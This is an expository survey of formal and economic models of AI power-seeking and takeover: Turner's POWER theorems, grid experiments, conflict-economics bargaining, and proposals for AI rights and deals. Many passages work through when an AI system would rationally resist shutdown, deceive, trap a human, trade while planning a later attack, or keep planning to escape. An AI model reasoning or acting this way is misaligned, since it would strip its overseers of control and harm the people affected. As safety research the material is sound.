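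An agent can also lose little when an attempt to gain power fails. If the port firm tries to bribe an official and he refuses but tells nobody, it can go on trading much as before. If its lawful business is worth 0.9 and a failed attempt leaves it with 0.8, the chance of success it needs to make the bribe worth trying falls from 90 percent to 50 percent. Carlsmith's framework covers lesser kinds of power-seeking as well as takeover, such as resisting shutdown or deceiving people, and a system could often try these at less risk. Evidence that an AI system would not start a war is therefore only weak evidence that it would not try to take power in small ways that are hard to detect.

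The value of control depends on what would be left to control. Someone might gladly rule a peaceful kingdom but have no use for one they could only win by destroying it with nuclear weapons. If an AI system had a lawful option worth 40 percent of the undamaged world, and losing a war would be worth nothing to it, it would need more than a 40 percent chance of winning to prefer a war that did no damage. That threshold would rise to 80 percent if the war halved the value of the world to the system.

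The threshold also shows why Bostrom's paperclip example works only if takeover carries almost no risk and requires almost no sacrifice of the system's other desires. Suppose a system wants to make just one paperclip, and is 99.9 percent sure that it has done so. If it values certainty of having the paperclip at 1 and losing it at 0, doing nothing more is worth 0.999, so a takeover attempt would need a more than 99.9 percent chance of success to be worthwhile. Carlsmith observes that even a 1 percent risk of losing the paperclip would make the plan much less attractive. Other desires could also outweigh the benefit, as they would for a person who cared about one paperclip but had to leave their family for a month to conquer the world. For a system that wants as many paperclips as possible, by contrast, a comfortable income might be worth a tiny fraction of full control.

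According to Carlsmith, the classic argument of Bostrom and Yudkowsky avoids most of these complications by assuming that an AI system could take over very easily and in many ways. Failure is then so unlikely that its consequences hardly matter. Scruples also matter less, because a system that will not lie or kill can probably find a method that it does not count as lying or killing. Even a slight preference for control is therefore enough to motivate a takeover. If takeover is difficult, or possible only by a few methods, the details of the system's motives become important again. Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, had already argued that systems with a poor chance of winning would have less reason to fight, depending on how much they could expect from cooperation.

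### Would an easier conquest make peace more attractive?

Barnett extends the point that an easy takeover can still be irrational. He argues that as conquest becomes easier, its benefits over compromise can shrink, so even small losses from fighting may make it a bad choice.

Barnett's argument works if the peaceful bargain improves as the system gets stronger. If failure is worth nothing, a system with a 30 percent chance of winning a war would accept a lawful option worth 40 percent as much as full control. Once its chance reaches 80 percent, the lawful option must be worth at least 80 percent as much to keep the peace. People might well offer that much, since a war would leave less to divide, although whether the two sides could reach and keep such a bargain is a separate problem. But if the system wants resources that people also want, avoiding war would mean handing over most of them.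 People could still become richer if the total grew fast enough, but their relative power would fall almost as far as it would after a defeat.

One commenter on Carlsmith's post expected the alternatives to takeover to be worth almost nothing to an AI system, because its values would hardly overlap with people's and people could not convincingly promise it a share of the future. Such a system belongs in the bottom row of the table, and Barnett's prosperous paperclip buyer near the top. Barnett's buyer also needs the legal right to own money and enforce contracts. Refusing AI systems these rights may let people keep more control over the economy, but it also makes lawful behaviour less valuable to any system that wants resources for itself.

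The same commenter worried that if people did make peaceful plans the most attractive, the system would choose plans that looked harmless while shifting the balance of power in its favour. Instead of trading forever or attacking now, a system could trade first and decide later whether to attack. For example, it might have a 20 percent chance of taking over today but expect an 80 percent chance in ten years. Trade would earn it resources in the meantime, so we could not infer from years of honest dealing whether it would eventually attack. Barnett thinks such a sudden betrayal is unlikely because he expects that no single AI system will ever be strong enough to overthrow existing institutions by surprise.

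### Lawful ways of taking power

When commenters pressed Barnett on his focus on violent and unlawful takeover, he conceded that his argument does not address a peaceful, lawful takeover in which people voluntarily hand over control. He focused on violence because he thinks that is what most people mean by a plot to take over the world.

One commenter replied with two deliberately extreme examples of what people might also fear. In the first, AI systems invent an ideology so persuasive that people willingly starve to feed a growing robot economy. In the second, the systems bribe politicians to legalize heat pollution, then cover the ocean floor with self-replicating factories that boil the seas and kill almost everyone. Barnett answered that honest persuasion is very hard to tell apart from propaganda in such speculative cases. He would count boiling the oceans as both violent and unlawful,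 unless bribery were legal and nobody tried to stop the factories. The commenter then replaced the bribes with legal lobbying and pointed out that people do not call coal companies violent, even though their pollution contributes to floods.

The examples are far-fetched, but the difficulty also arises on a smaller scale. The island's medicine firm could gain its hold over parliament without breaking any law. Under Carlsmith's comparison, this would count as a takeover only if the firm chose its plan partly because it expected to gain control. Barnett's argument gives the firm a reason to prefer business to war, but no reason to stop when business starts to reduce other people's power.

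### What each side has to show

Defenders can argue that some AI systems will be able to take over so easily that almost any preference for control is enough. This argument assumes little about the systems' goals but a lot about their abilities and about how poorly people and other AI systems would resist. Otherwise, defenders have to show that the systems will value control far more than anything they could get lawfully, will plan far enough ahead to use it, and will have a high enough chance of success to make the attempt worthwhile given those preferences. Carlsmith has accepted that the discussion of instrumental convergence was among the weakest parts of his 2021 report. For systems that could not take over very easily, he sees no clean argument for expecting harmful power-seeking, only a list of challenges that become more worrying as takeover gets easier.

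To show that a violent takeover is unlikely, critics must show that AI systems will get enough of what they want by lawful means, either because their goals are modest or because the law lets them earn a great deal. They must also show that this will remain true as AI systems' chances of winning a fight improve. Examples of people who prefer wages to theft are not enough to establish this. To conclude that people will keep their power, critics must also show that AI systems' lawful gains will not give them control over the things people depend on.

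## Formal models of one agent's power against another's

With a precise measure of each agent's power, researchers can prove whether one agent's gain must be another's loss. Most formal work on AI and power began with a single agent, so its best-known theorems are about what an agent would seek for itself. A few researchers have since added a second agent.

### Power as a set of lotteries

Tarsney treats power as the range of things an agent could bring about. Agents rarely control outcomes completely, so he works with *lotteries*, lists of possible outcomes with a probability for each. An islander who can sail to market today or tomorrow is choosing between two lotteries over a good price, a bad price and a shipwreck. One situation gives an agent more power than another if it lets the agent choose from a larger set of lotteries. Survival brings power because a dead agent has only one lottery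 left, and a living agent could usually get the same lottery by doing nothing.

Tarsney then considers an agent with random goals that always picks the lottery with the best average result by its own standards. If one option offers every lottery that another offers, plus others, the agent can't do worse by taking the larger set and might do better, so it is more likely than not to take it. If the larger set extends beyond the smaller one in every direction, the agent can take whatever it would have chosen from the smaller set and shift a little more probability towards something it prefers. It is then almost certain to take the larger set, and would run at least a small risk to get it.

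Few real choices are so simple, because most options open some possibilities and close others. Suppose four candidates want to run the island's port and the islanders will draw lots to choose one. An AI system can either veto one candidate, which leaves the other three with a 1/3 chance each, or endorse one, which raises that candidate's chance to 1/2 and leaves the others with 1/6 each. If the system could work with anyone except one candidate, it should use the veto, since an endorsement would still leave that candidate a 1/6 chance. If it could work with only one of the four, it should endorse that candidate, whose chance would then be 1/2 instead of 1/3.

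Tarsney uses a general version of this example to prove that no complete ranking of situations by power can reliably predict which one an agent with random goals is more likely to choose. To make that prediction, one has to know something about the goals, such as whether the agent is easy or hard to please.

The main exception is *absolute power*, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. It includes both the veto and the endorsement, and no agent of this kind can do better with anything else. Near-absolute power is nearly as attractive, so most goals would make it tempting to an AI system with a good chance of getting it, unless the system's other prospects were already very good or the attempt required it to give up a great deal. The theory predicts much less in a world like today's, where even the most powerful people have no hope of near-absolute power.

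In Tarsney's pizza example, the deferential friends all have absolute power over the toppings at once, and nobody has to lose anything. But his definition implies that absolute power is easy to lose. If one friend insists on refusing anchovies, none of the others has absolute power any longer. Among agents who want different things and will not give way, at most one can have it, and only by overcoming everyone else's vetoes. The argument that most goals favour seeking power is therefore strongest for absolute power, the kind that is hardest to share.

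### Turner's POWER

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, measured power with a single number. Their agent moves step by step through a finite set of states and receives a reward in each. Its goal is to collect as much reward as possible, so a different assignment of rewards to states is a different goal. The POWER of a state *s* is

POWER(*s*) = [(1 − γ) / γ] × average over goals *R* of [*V*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)]

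Here *V*(*s*) is the largest total reward the agent could collect from *s* onwards if its goal were *R*. The discount rate γ, a number between 0 and 1, describes how far ahead the agent looks. A reward one step away counts γ times as much as a reward now, and one two steps away counts γ² times as much. The formula subtracts *R*(*s*), the present state's reward, because the agent doesn't control where it starts. The fraction at the front turns the total into an average per step, which stops it from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

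Suppose the reward in each state is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1. An agent that is permanently shut down can only receive that state's reward, which is 1/2 on average, so the shutdown state has a POWER of 1/2. If the agent can instead enter either of two rooms and stay in the better one, its POWER is 2/3, because the larger of two such numbers is 2/3 on average. With *n* rooms, its POWER is *n*/(*n* + 1).

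Turner and colleagues proved that, in many environments, most goals make it optimal to keep options open. By "most" they mean that if one rearranges any goal's rewards among the states in every possible way, at least as many arrangements favour the part of the environment with more options as favour the part with fewer. Shutdown is a single state with no way out, so agents that care about their long-run average reward tend to avoid it. For the same reason, most goals would lead a Pac-Man player to avoid the ghosts, even if the goal had nothing to do with the game's usual score. In one of their examples, however, seeking POWER is a detour for most goals. Turner and Tadepalli (2022) extended the theory to many decision-makers that are not optimal.

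### The conjecture about other agents

From these results, Turner and colleagues conjectured that far-sighted optimal agents tend to accumulate resources "to the detriment of any other agents in the environment". They did not prove this, and wrote that they did not yet formally understand if, when or why seeking POWER would disempower others. Their model has only one agent, so the ghosts in Pac-Man, for example, are part of the environment and have no POWER to lose. In his dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Turner argues informally that AI agents with misspecified objectives will compete with people for resources, because resources are limited.

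Thorstad objects that the theorems don't support the conjecture. An agent has more POWER when it is better placed to achieve its goals, and an agent that wanted to save the whales or benefit humanity would seek POWER too. He also doubts that we can learn much about any particular agent by counting rearrangements of its values. An agent that values shutdown above everything else will shut itself down, however many rearrangements of its values would have led it to keep running.

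Thorstad objects with a thought experiment in which designers replace the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, from which the agent can never return. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorem implies that most goals favour going there, so designers could make agents harmless just by teaching them about it. A sensible agent would probably notice that the states in Dreamland are much the same and treat them as one. But then we can't predict what the agent will do by counting states, which also undermines the argument that it would avoid shutdown.

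Turner has since become more cautious about models of this kind. In a note at the top of a post by Jacob Stavrianos, whose research he supervised, he warns against the misconception that reward functions specify an AI system's goals. Rewards change a system during training, but the system need not end up wanting them. An average over possible rewards may therefore be a poor guide to the goals of trained systems.

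Even if resources are limited and an agent does seek POWER, the cost to others can vary enormously. Suppose an island has ten coves, and an AI system and a fisher divide them up. Each can fish in only one cove at a time, and each cove is worth a random amount between 0 and 1 to the system and a separate random amount to the fisher. Turner's formula then gives these figures:

| Coves held by the AI system | Coves held by the fisher | AI system's POWER | Fisher's POWER | Total |
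|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 1.40 |
| 2 | 8 | 0.67 | 0.89 | 1.56 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 1.67 |
| 8 | 2 | 0.89 | 0.67 | 1.56 |
| 9 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 1.40 |

The division is constant-sum in coves but not in POWER. When the AI system takes its second cove, it gains 0.17 and the fisher loses 0.01. When it takes its ninth, it gains 0.01 and the fisher loses 0.17. A system like this has little reason to take the last few coves, and even a small deterrent, such as a lawsuit, could stop it from taking them.

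But if the system could fish in all its coves at once and always wanted more fish, each cove would be worth 0.5 to it on average, so it would have as much reason to take a ninth cove as a second. The conjecture is therefore much more plausible for agents that can always use more of everything than for agents that want more choice.

### When powers add up to a constant

Stavrianos extended POWER to games with several players. Each player knows how likely the others are to have various goals, but not which goals they actually have. A player's POWER is the best result it could get if everyone else kept playing as they do now, averaged over its own possible goals. Tarsney takes a similar approach in the pizza example, considering what each friend could get given how the others would behave.

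Stavrianos proved that in a constant-sum game with a total payoff of *c*, the players' POWERs add up to at least *c*. They add up to exactly *c* if and only if the players are in a *Nash equilibrium*, meaning that no player could do better by changing only its own strategy. In outline, the proof is:

1. The payoffs add up to *c* in every outcome, so the players' average payoffs also add up to *c*, whatever strategies they use.
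2. A player can always carry on as before, so its POWER is at least as large as its present average payoff. The POWERs therefore add up to at least *c*.
3. The total is exactly *c* only if nobody's POWER is larger than their present payoff. Nobody can then do better by changing strategy alone, which is the definition of an equilibrium.

In matching pennies, where Alice scores 1 if the coins match and Bob scores 1 if they differ, *c* is 1.

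| Alice's strategy | Bob's strategy | Alice's POWER | Bob's POWER | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Random | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Always heads | Random | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Always heads | Always heads | 1 | 1 | 2 |

If both play at random, neither can expect to win more than half the time. If Alice always plays heads while Bob plays at random, she still can't expect to win more than half the time, but Bob could win every round by switching to tails. If both always play heads, Alice wins every round, so her POWER is 1. Bob's POWER is also 1, because he could win every round by switching to tails if Alice kept playing heads. Their total POWER is therefore 2, although only one of them can win each round.

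Suppose Alice now learns to play at random instead of always playing heads, while Bob continues to play at random. Her POWER stays at 0.5, but his falls from 1 to 0.5 because he can no longer exploit her predictability. Stavrianos concludes that power becomes scarcer as agents get smarter and make fewer mistakes. Similarly, if an AI-run shipping firm set its prices badly, the island's merchants could profit. They would lose that opportunity once its pricing improved, even if the firm did not intend to harm them.

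When both players play as well as they can, anything that raises one player's POWER lowers the other's by the same amount. For example, if Alice could see Bob's coin before she chose hers, her POWER would rise to 1 and his would fall to 0. An AI system that could predict people far better than they could predict it would have the same kind of advantage in any contest that really was constant-sum.

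The result is very different if Alice and Bob instead both get 1 when the coins match and 0 when they differ. If both always play heads, each has a POWER of 1 and receives 1, so being predictable now helps them both.

Stavrianos suspects that when players have identical rewards, their POWERs add up to the largest possible total. In this game, identical rewards are not enough, because the players also have to coordinate. If both choose at random, each has a POWER of only 0.5, and neither can do better by changing strategy alone. People and an AI system with the same goals could likewise fail to get what they want because neither knew what the other would do.

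The theorem assumes that the players' interests are completely opposed, so it cannot establish whether people and AI systems are in such a game. Stavrianos suggests a broader principle, which he calls *power-scarcity*, that in games with several agents one player tends to gain POWER at another's expense. But he proved a result only for constant-sum games. When agents' goals differ without being completely opposed, whether one gains POWER at another's expense depends on the environment.

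### Two agents on a grid

Edouard Harris and Simon Suo (2022), in *Instrumental convergence: scale and physical interactions*, and in an earlier post in the same series, calculated the POWER of two agents that move around a grid. One agent stands for a human and the other for a powerful AI system. Their method has four steps:

1. The human learns the best way to move for each of many random goals, while the AI system moves at random.
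2. Harris and Suo freeze the human's behaviour.
3. The AI system learns the best way to move for each of its own goals, given how the human now behaves.
4. Harris and Suo calculate both agents' POWER for every pair of positions.

They freeze the human's behaviour because they expect powerful AI systems to learn so much faster than people that people will seem to stand still. This gives the AI system an advantage similar to Alice's when she can see Bob's coin. It also changes what the human's POWER means. Stavrianos defines POWER as the best a player could do against the others' present behaviour, but in the grid the human's POWER is what it gets from habits it learned before the AI system had any purpose of its own.

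The first grid has three rows of three cells. Each of the two agents can be in any of the nine cells, so there are 81 possible states. The agents can share a cell and pass through each other, so neither can block the other. The centre is usually the best position because it offers the most moves.

When the agents had identical goals, they had identical POWER in every state. The human had slightly more POWER when it stood in a corner and the AI system in the centre (0.921) than when their positions were reversed (0.914). The AI system was better at getting what they both wanted, so the human gained more when the system could move freely than when the human could.

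Harris and Suo then gave the agents unrelated goals and measured the correlation between their POWERs across the 81 states. It was about −0.5, where −1 would mean that one POWER always rose as the other fell. In states where the AI system had more POWER, the human tended to have less, although neither agent had any goal of harming the other. Harris and Suo call this "instrumental misalignment-by-default".

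In another experiment, the agents had partly aligned goals, which were identical in some cases and unrelated in the rest. The correlation between the goals had to reach about 0.2 before the correlation between the agents' POWERs rose to zero. This figure depends heavily on how the two kinds of case were mixed, so we can't infer from it how closely a real AI system's goals would have to match people's.

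In the small grid, the human lost POWER when the AI system moved to the centre. The AI system's POWER hardly depended on the human's position, and it gained almost nothing from having the human in a corner, so it had little reason to restrict the human deliberately. The human's loss was a side effect of the AI system's freedom. A negative correlation between two agents' POWER can arise in this way or because one agent benefits from holding the other back, and the correlation alone is not enough to tell which.

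### Blocking the way

Harris and Suo next used a maze of 31 cells and compared two rules. Under the first rule, the agents could share a cell as before. Under the second, they could not, so each could physically block the other. In both cases the agents had unrelated goals, and the correlations between their POWERs were:

| Agents | Sharing a cell allowed | Sharing a cell banned |
|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted (γ = 0.1) | −0.54 | −0.45 |
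| Far-sighted (γ = 0.99) | −0.32 | −0.45 |

A reward two steps away counted for only a hundredth of an immediate reward to the short-sighted agents, while a reward 100 steps away still counted for more than a third of an immediate one to the far-sighted agents.

The ban reduced the conflict between the short-sighted agents, because it gave them a shared interest in keeping apart. Without the ban, the human's POWER was 0.680 when the AI system stood right beside the human in a corridor, and 0.653 when the AI system stood further away at a junction, where it had more choices. With the ban, these figures were 0.640 and 0.651, so the human had more POWER when the AI system was at the junction. The AI system also had less POWER when the human was next to it.

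Among far-sighted agents, the ban made the conflict worse. The maze has a dead-end corridor in one corner, and the AI system could trap the human there by standing in the right place. The AI system's POWER was highest when it was close enough to do this, and the human's POWER in the corridor was much lower. Here the AI system did benefit from restricting the human. Harris and Suo noticed that this advantage appeared quite suddenly, somewhere above γ = 0.9, as they made the agents more far-sighted.

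When the agents could share a cell, far-sighted agents were less opposed than short-sighted ones. The danger in this maze came from combining long-term planning with a narrow passage that one agent could block.

### How much the grid can show

Harris and Suo ran hundreds of experiments but describe only a handful in detail. They call their results existence proofs of some interesting effects, based on anecdotal examples rather than a systematic study. In the experiments they describe, agents with unrelated goals competed quite consistently, but some of the model's assumptions make competition more likely.

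The most important assumption is that each agent receives a separate random reward for every combination of positions. The human therefore cares as much about the AI system's position as about its own, and when the AI system takes a step, the value of every cell changes for the human. If each agent cared only about its own cell and the two could share cells, neither could affect the other, and the correlation between their POWERs would be zero. The figure of −0.5 therefore comes from unrelated preferences about a shared situation, and agents with unrelated preferences about separate things might have no reason to conflict.

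Real cases fall between these extremes. A fisher may not care which warehouse an AI-run firm uses, but would care if the firm filled in the harbour to build one. Defenders of Turner's conjecture could argue that a system with large enough plans would change much of the world people live in, which would make the grid the better comparison. That argument depends on how large an AI system's plans would be, and a calculation that already includes the interference cannot settle that.

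The human in the grid also cannot adapt. It learned to move around an AI system that wandered at random, and it keeps moving the same way after the system has learned to take advantage of it. Real people might choose another route, pass a law or disconnect the system, so the human's losses in the grid are probably larger than they would be if it could respond. The assumption that the human cannot adapt would be more realistic if AI systems learned far faster than institutions could react. Harris and Suo also found in early tests that the AI system's behaviour while the human was learning affected the results fairly strongly.

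Finally, the agents cannot produce anything, trade or bargain. They can help or obstruct each other only by moving. A far-sighted AI system that could trap the human in the corridor cannot offer to release the human in return for a service, and the human cannot offer the system anything to stay away. Economists' models of trade and war include production and exchange, so economists can use them to compare what an agent would gain by blocking the passage with what it would earn by keeping it open.

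## Economic models of trading, taking and war

In some models an agent can produce, trade or seize, and we can work out which pays best.

### When an indifferent agent strips a region

The simplest of these models has a single decision-maker. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) divides the universe into regions, each in some state. At each step, the agent divides resources from a shared pool among the regions and chooses an action in each. Some actions use up resources and others bring in more. The agent scores the final state of each region and follows the plan with the highest total score.

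The theorems rest on what Benson-Tilsen and Soares call a *cheap lunch*, a series of actions that ties up some resources for a while but returns them all with something extra. Solar panels, for example, take energy to make but later collect more than they cost. There are three results:

1. If the agent doesn't care what happens in a region, and a cheap lunch there would not disrupt its best plan, then at least one of its best plans draws resources from the region.
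2. If those resources would also let it do better elsewhere than it could without them, all of its best plans draw resources from the region.
3. This remains true of an agent that does care about the region, as long as it gains more elsewhere than it could possibly lose there by its own standards.

The theorems apply however the agent gets the resources, whether it buys timber from islanders or drives them off and fells the trees. Benson-Tilsen and Soares conclude that the agent will trade only while trade brings in more than force. Say an AI system could gain 10 units of resources by trading with an island or 50 by seizing it. If seizing the island used up 45 units, the system would trade, because seizure would leave it with a net gain of only 5. If better weapons cut the 45 units to 20, it would seize the island for a net gain of 30.

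Plentiful resources elsewhere would not protect the islanders. The agent can act in every region at once, so even if it could collect far more energy among the asteroids, it would still take the island's energy unless doing so used up more resources than it gained.

Caring about the region may not protect people either. In a toy example called the Bit Universe, each region is a row of bits, and the agent wants as many 1s as possible. It can burn any bit for a unit of energy, turning the bit into a useless X, and it can spend a unit of energy to change a 0 into a 1. If people live in a region of four bits and like the pattern 0110, an agent that is indifferent to the region will burn at least three of the four bits, provided it has enough 0s to change elsewhere. An agent that cares about this region above all others, and has bits to burn elsewhere, will burn them for the energy to change both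 0s, leaving 1111 instead of the pattern people like.

Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, finds these results unsurprising. He cares little about coffee beans and grinds them every morning, and an AI system that cared as little about people would also treat them badly. He argues that anyone arguing for catastrophe must give a reason to expect such indifference, or trade-offs large enough to disempower humanity permanently. Most decision-makers sometimes make smaller trade-offs, such as moving some resources from one region to another, and he thinks they should.

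Thorstad also points out that designers could give the human region a high weight, so that the agent would move resources into it. They could make the agent risk-averse, or multiply the value of each act by the probability that people would not judge it catastrophic. A plan worth 100 with a 10 percent chance of passing that test would count for 10, or for 1 if they squared the probability. Thorstad thinks that assuming none of this would work means imagining a "wise fool", an agent clever enough to defeat humanity but too crude to take in the reasons against it.

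The Bit Universe is a partial answer to the first of these suggestions. Giving the region a high weight stops the agent from stripping it but not from rearranging it, so designers would also have to make the agent value the right things there. Thorstad is right that the theorems give no reason to think designers would fail at this.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that their agent is more or less omniscient, and that the model includes other agents only through predictions about each region. The islanders can therefore make seizure require more resources, but they cannot choose how hard to resist or offer the agent a better deal.

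### Dividing effort between production and fighting

Economists who study conflict let both sides choose. In models that Jack Hirshleifer, Stergios Skaperdas and others developed in the 1980s and 1990s, each side divides its resources between producing and fighting. A common formula for the result is

A's share of total output = *F*ₐᵐ / (*F*ₐᵐ + *F*ᵦᵐ)

*F*ₐ and *F*ᵦ are the resources that sides A and B put into fighting, and *m* measures how decisive an advantage in fighting is. If A puts in twice as much as B, it gets two-thirds of the output when *m* is 1 and about 94 percent when *m* is 4. The formula can also be read as A's chance of winning everything.

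The table applies the formula to two sides with 100 units between them. Each unit produces one unit of output if its owner doesn't spend it on fighting, and each side makes its best choice given what the other does.

| Resources at the start | *m* | Spent on fighting | Output | Final shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 and 50 | 1 | 25 and 25 | 50 | 25 and 25 |
| 70 and 30 | 1 | 25 and 25 | 50 | 25 and 25 |
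| 90 and 10 | 1 | 21.6 and 10 | 68.4 | 46.8 and 21.6 |
| 90 and 10 | 4 | 19.2 and 10 | 70.8 | 65.9 and 4.8 |

Two equal sides put half of their resources into arms, and each ends up with half of what it would have kept if neither had armed. When *m* is 1, the weaker side finishes with more than it started with, going from 10 units to 21.6, because the richer side produces most of the output, which is well worth fighting over. Hirshleifer called this the paradox of power.

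If fighting were this indecisive, people could do fairly well even against AI systems with nine times their resources. But a weak AI system would also have good reason to fight people. When *m* is 4, by contrast, the weaker side loses more than half of what it had. Nobody knows what *m* would be in a conflict between people and AI systems. It might be high if one successful cyberattack could disable most of the other side's defences.

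Skaperdas showed in 1992 that two sides without property rights do not always fight, but that one may dominate the other even when they cooperate. Other things being equal, the side that is better at producing has less power, because it gives up more output when it arms.

### Why fight at all?

In 1995 the political scientist James Fearon asked why rational states ever go to war. The LessWrong essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* illustrates the puzzle with a state that has an 80 percent chance of beating its neighbour. The two states could instead divide what they would fight over, roughly according to their relative strength, and both would be better off because they would avoid the costs of war.

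The philosopher Simon Goldstein applies Fearon's model to AI in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025). He considers AI systems that have roughly human abilities and whose goals conflict with people's. In the model, a side's power is its chance of winning a war. The two sides' chances add up to 1, so power in this sense is constant-sum, although the total that the two sides end up with can vary.

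Suppose people and an AI system hold 50 units each. Peaceful trade would raise the total to 120, while a war would leave 80 to the winner and nothing to the loser. The AI system would win with a probability of 0.95, so war is worth an average of 0.95 × 80 = 76 to the AI system and 0.05 × 80 = 4 to people. Both would therefore do better on average under a peaceful split that gives people more than 4 but less than 44 of the 120 units and the AI system the rest.

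Peace is the rational choice, but it still leaves people with less than the 50 they started with. An even split of the 120 would not keep the peace, because the AI system would get only 60 and expects 76 from a war. If the two sides shared the gains from peace equally, people would get 24, or a fifth of the total. They would lose both absolute and relative power even without a war.

How much people lose depends mainly on the AI system's chance of winning:

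| AI system's chance of winning | People's average from war | People's possible share in peace | People's share if both gain equally from peace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40 | 40 to 80 | 60 |
| 75% | 20 | 20 to 60 | 40 |
| 87.5% | 10 | 10 to 50 | 30 |
| 95% | 4 | 4 to 44 | 24 |

If larger gains from trade raised the total to 126, the AI system could take its 76 and still leave people with 50. If the total reached 152, an even split would give the AI system its 76 and so avoid war. Critics such as Barnett, who expect AI systems to prefer trade to war, may therefore be right, but they still have to explain why the terms of trade would be good for people.

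### Why bargains fail

The two sides may disagree about who would win a war. Each knows things about its own strength that the other does not, and has reason to exaggerate it. If the AI system puts its chance of winning at 95 percent but people put it at 30 percent, the AI system expects 76 from war and people expect 56. Together they would demand 132, but only 120 is available. With these numbers, the two estimates must differ by more than 50 percentage points for every bargain to fail. If peace brought no gains from trade and the total stayed at 100, a difference of more than 25 points would be enough.

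Goldstein thinks people and AI systems are especially likely to disagree about who would win a war. An AI system's score on a multiple-choice test does not show how likely it is to win a war, and the two sides have no earlier wars to learn from. Developers also have little insight into how a trained system will pursue its goals. Many people may see AI systems as docile tools and assume that humans could not lose to them, which would leave nothing to negotiate.

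The two sides may also want something they cannot divide, such as control of the only port on an island. Robert Powell, another political scientist, argued in 2006 that this isn't a separate cause of war. The two sides could draw lots for the port, with the same odds each would have of winning a war, and save whatever the fighting would have destroyed. But whoever lost the draw might then go to war anyway.

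Powell's main concern was this inability to make binding promises, which is most dangerous when one side is growing stronger. Suppose the AI system has a 30 percent chance of winning a war this year but a 95 percent chance from next year. Peace produces 120 a year for four years, while a war this year leaves the winner with 80 a year.

- If people attack now, they can expect 0.7 × 4 × 80 = 224.
- If they wait, the AI system could give them all 120 this year. After that, they can rely only on what a war would get them, which is 4 a year. This makes 132.
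- If the AI system keeps sharing the gains from peace equally after it has become strong, people get 24 a year from next year, or 192 in all.

People therefore do better to attack, although four years of peace would produce 480 and war leaves only 320. The AI system would be willing to promise them more from next year on, but it would have no reason to keep the promise once it was strong. If it foresaw the attack, it might strike first. Goldstein notes that Fearon thought bargaining could still prevent war when power shifts gradually, but worries that AI systems could improve in sudden jumps or speed up their own improvement.

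Some bargains would themselves shift power. If people want an off-switch and an AI system wants the right to improve itself, any concession will change what each side can demand next time. Goldstein sees no obvious compromise, because even a limited right to self-improvement would shift some power.

If war broke out, the two sides might find it hard to limit. Human enemies sometimes settle on limits without discussing them, such as stopping at a coastline or sparing each other's cities, but AI systems may have no cities, civilians or territory for an enemy to spare. Goldstein suggests that people could give AI systems territory, measure their abilities better, cap improvements in those abilities, or let them take part in democratic politics. The cap would address the shift in power most directly, but an AI system that was already strong would have to agree to it.

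### Rights as a way out of conflict

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, argue that the law itself makes conflict more likely. An AI system is now its owner's property, and the owner may delete or retrain it at will. A company has good reason to replace a system that shares 40 percent of its goals with one that shares 80 percent, and the state would help the company if the first system resisted. Threatening the system with punishment would not deter it, because it already expects deletion. In each cell of their table, the first payoff is the AI system's and the second is people's:

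| | People attack | People ignore the AI system |
|---|---|---|
| **AI system attacks** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **AI system ignores people** | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other side does. So both attack and get 1,000 each, when they could have had 3,000. This is a *prisoner's dilemma*, a game in which each side's best choice leads to a result that is worse for both. Salib and Goldstein chose the numbers for illustration, and they accept that other games might fit the situation better. They focus on the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest to escape.

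One might try to protect AI systems from the worst treatment, for instance by banning their deletion. People could still make them work mainly for human goals. The payoffs then become:

| | People exploit the AI system | People ignore the AI system |
|---|---|---|
| **AI system attacks** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **AI system obeys** | 1,500, 3,500 | 3,000, 3,000 |

The AI system now does better by obeying when people exploit it, and people do better by exploiting it, so neither side has reason to change. But Salib and Goldstein consider this peace fragile. If a one-sided attack in the original game were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, people would have to give up more than 1,000 to make the AI system obey. That would leave them with less than 3,000, so they would prefer to ignore the AI system, which would then attack. People would also be tempted to withdraw the protection later, because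 everything it gives AI systems comes from people.

Salib and Goldstein therefore propose to give AI systems the rights that corporations already have, to make contracts, own property and sue for damages. These rights make exchange possible between parties that do not trust each other. In their example of a single sale, one side's payoff is:

| What happens | Without a contract | With a contract |
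|---|---|---|
| Neither side performs | 1 | 1 |
| Only this side performs | 0 | 2 |
| Only the other side performs | 5 | 2 |
| Both sides perform | 3 | 3 |

Each side does better to cheat unless there is a contract that lets a cheated party go to court. Under such a contract, an AI system might design a vaccine in return for computing capacity, which it could use for its own goals. On these figures, each exchange gains a side only 2 compared with no deal, but a war would end all future exchanges. Attacking a peaceful opponent gains 2,000 more than peace without trade, so peace is the better choice for a side that expects more than 1,000 future exchanges. Salib and Goldstein expect many billions of them.

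However, trade does not remove the equilibrium in which both sides attack. If people are about to attack, the AI system gets nothing by ignoring them and 1,000 by fighting back, no matter how many exchanges it had hoped for. Both sides now prefer peace, but only if each expects the other to keep it. Salib and Goldstein argue that the law could help here too, by providing an arrangement that both sides can recognize and expect each other to follow.

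### Deals with individual systems

People could also make deals with AI systems without first changing the law. Center on Long-Term Risk's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* lists what these deals could cover, including shares of computing capacity, pay for AI systems' labour, and promises not to sabotage work on alignment. People should have to give up the least in such deals while they are still much stronger. If the AI system in the example had only a 5 percent chance of winning, war would be worth 4 to it, and it should accept any peaceful share above 4.

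A weak AI system that makes a deal with people runs the risk that they will break it. Salib and Goldstein point out that an owner can now promise a system part of the proceeds from its work and break the promise without penalty. A system that expected this would do better to refuse the deal, or to accept it and keep planning to escape.

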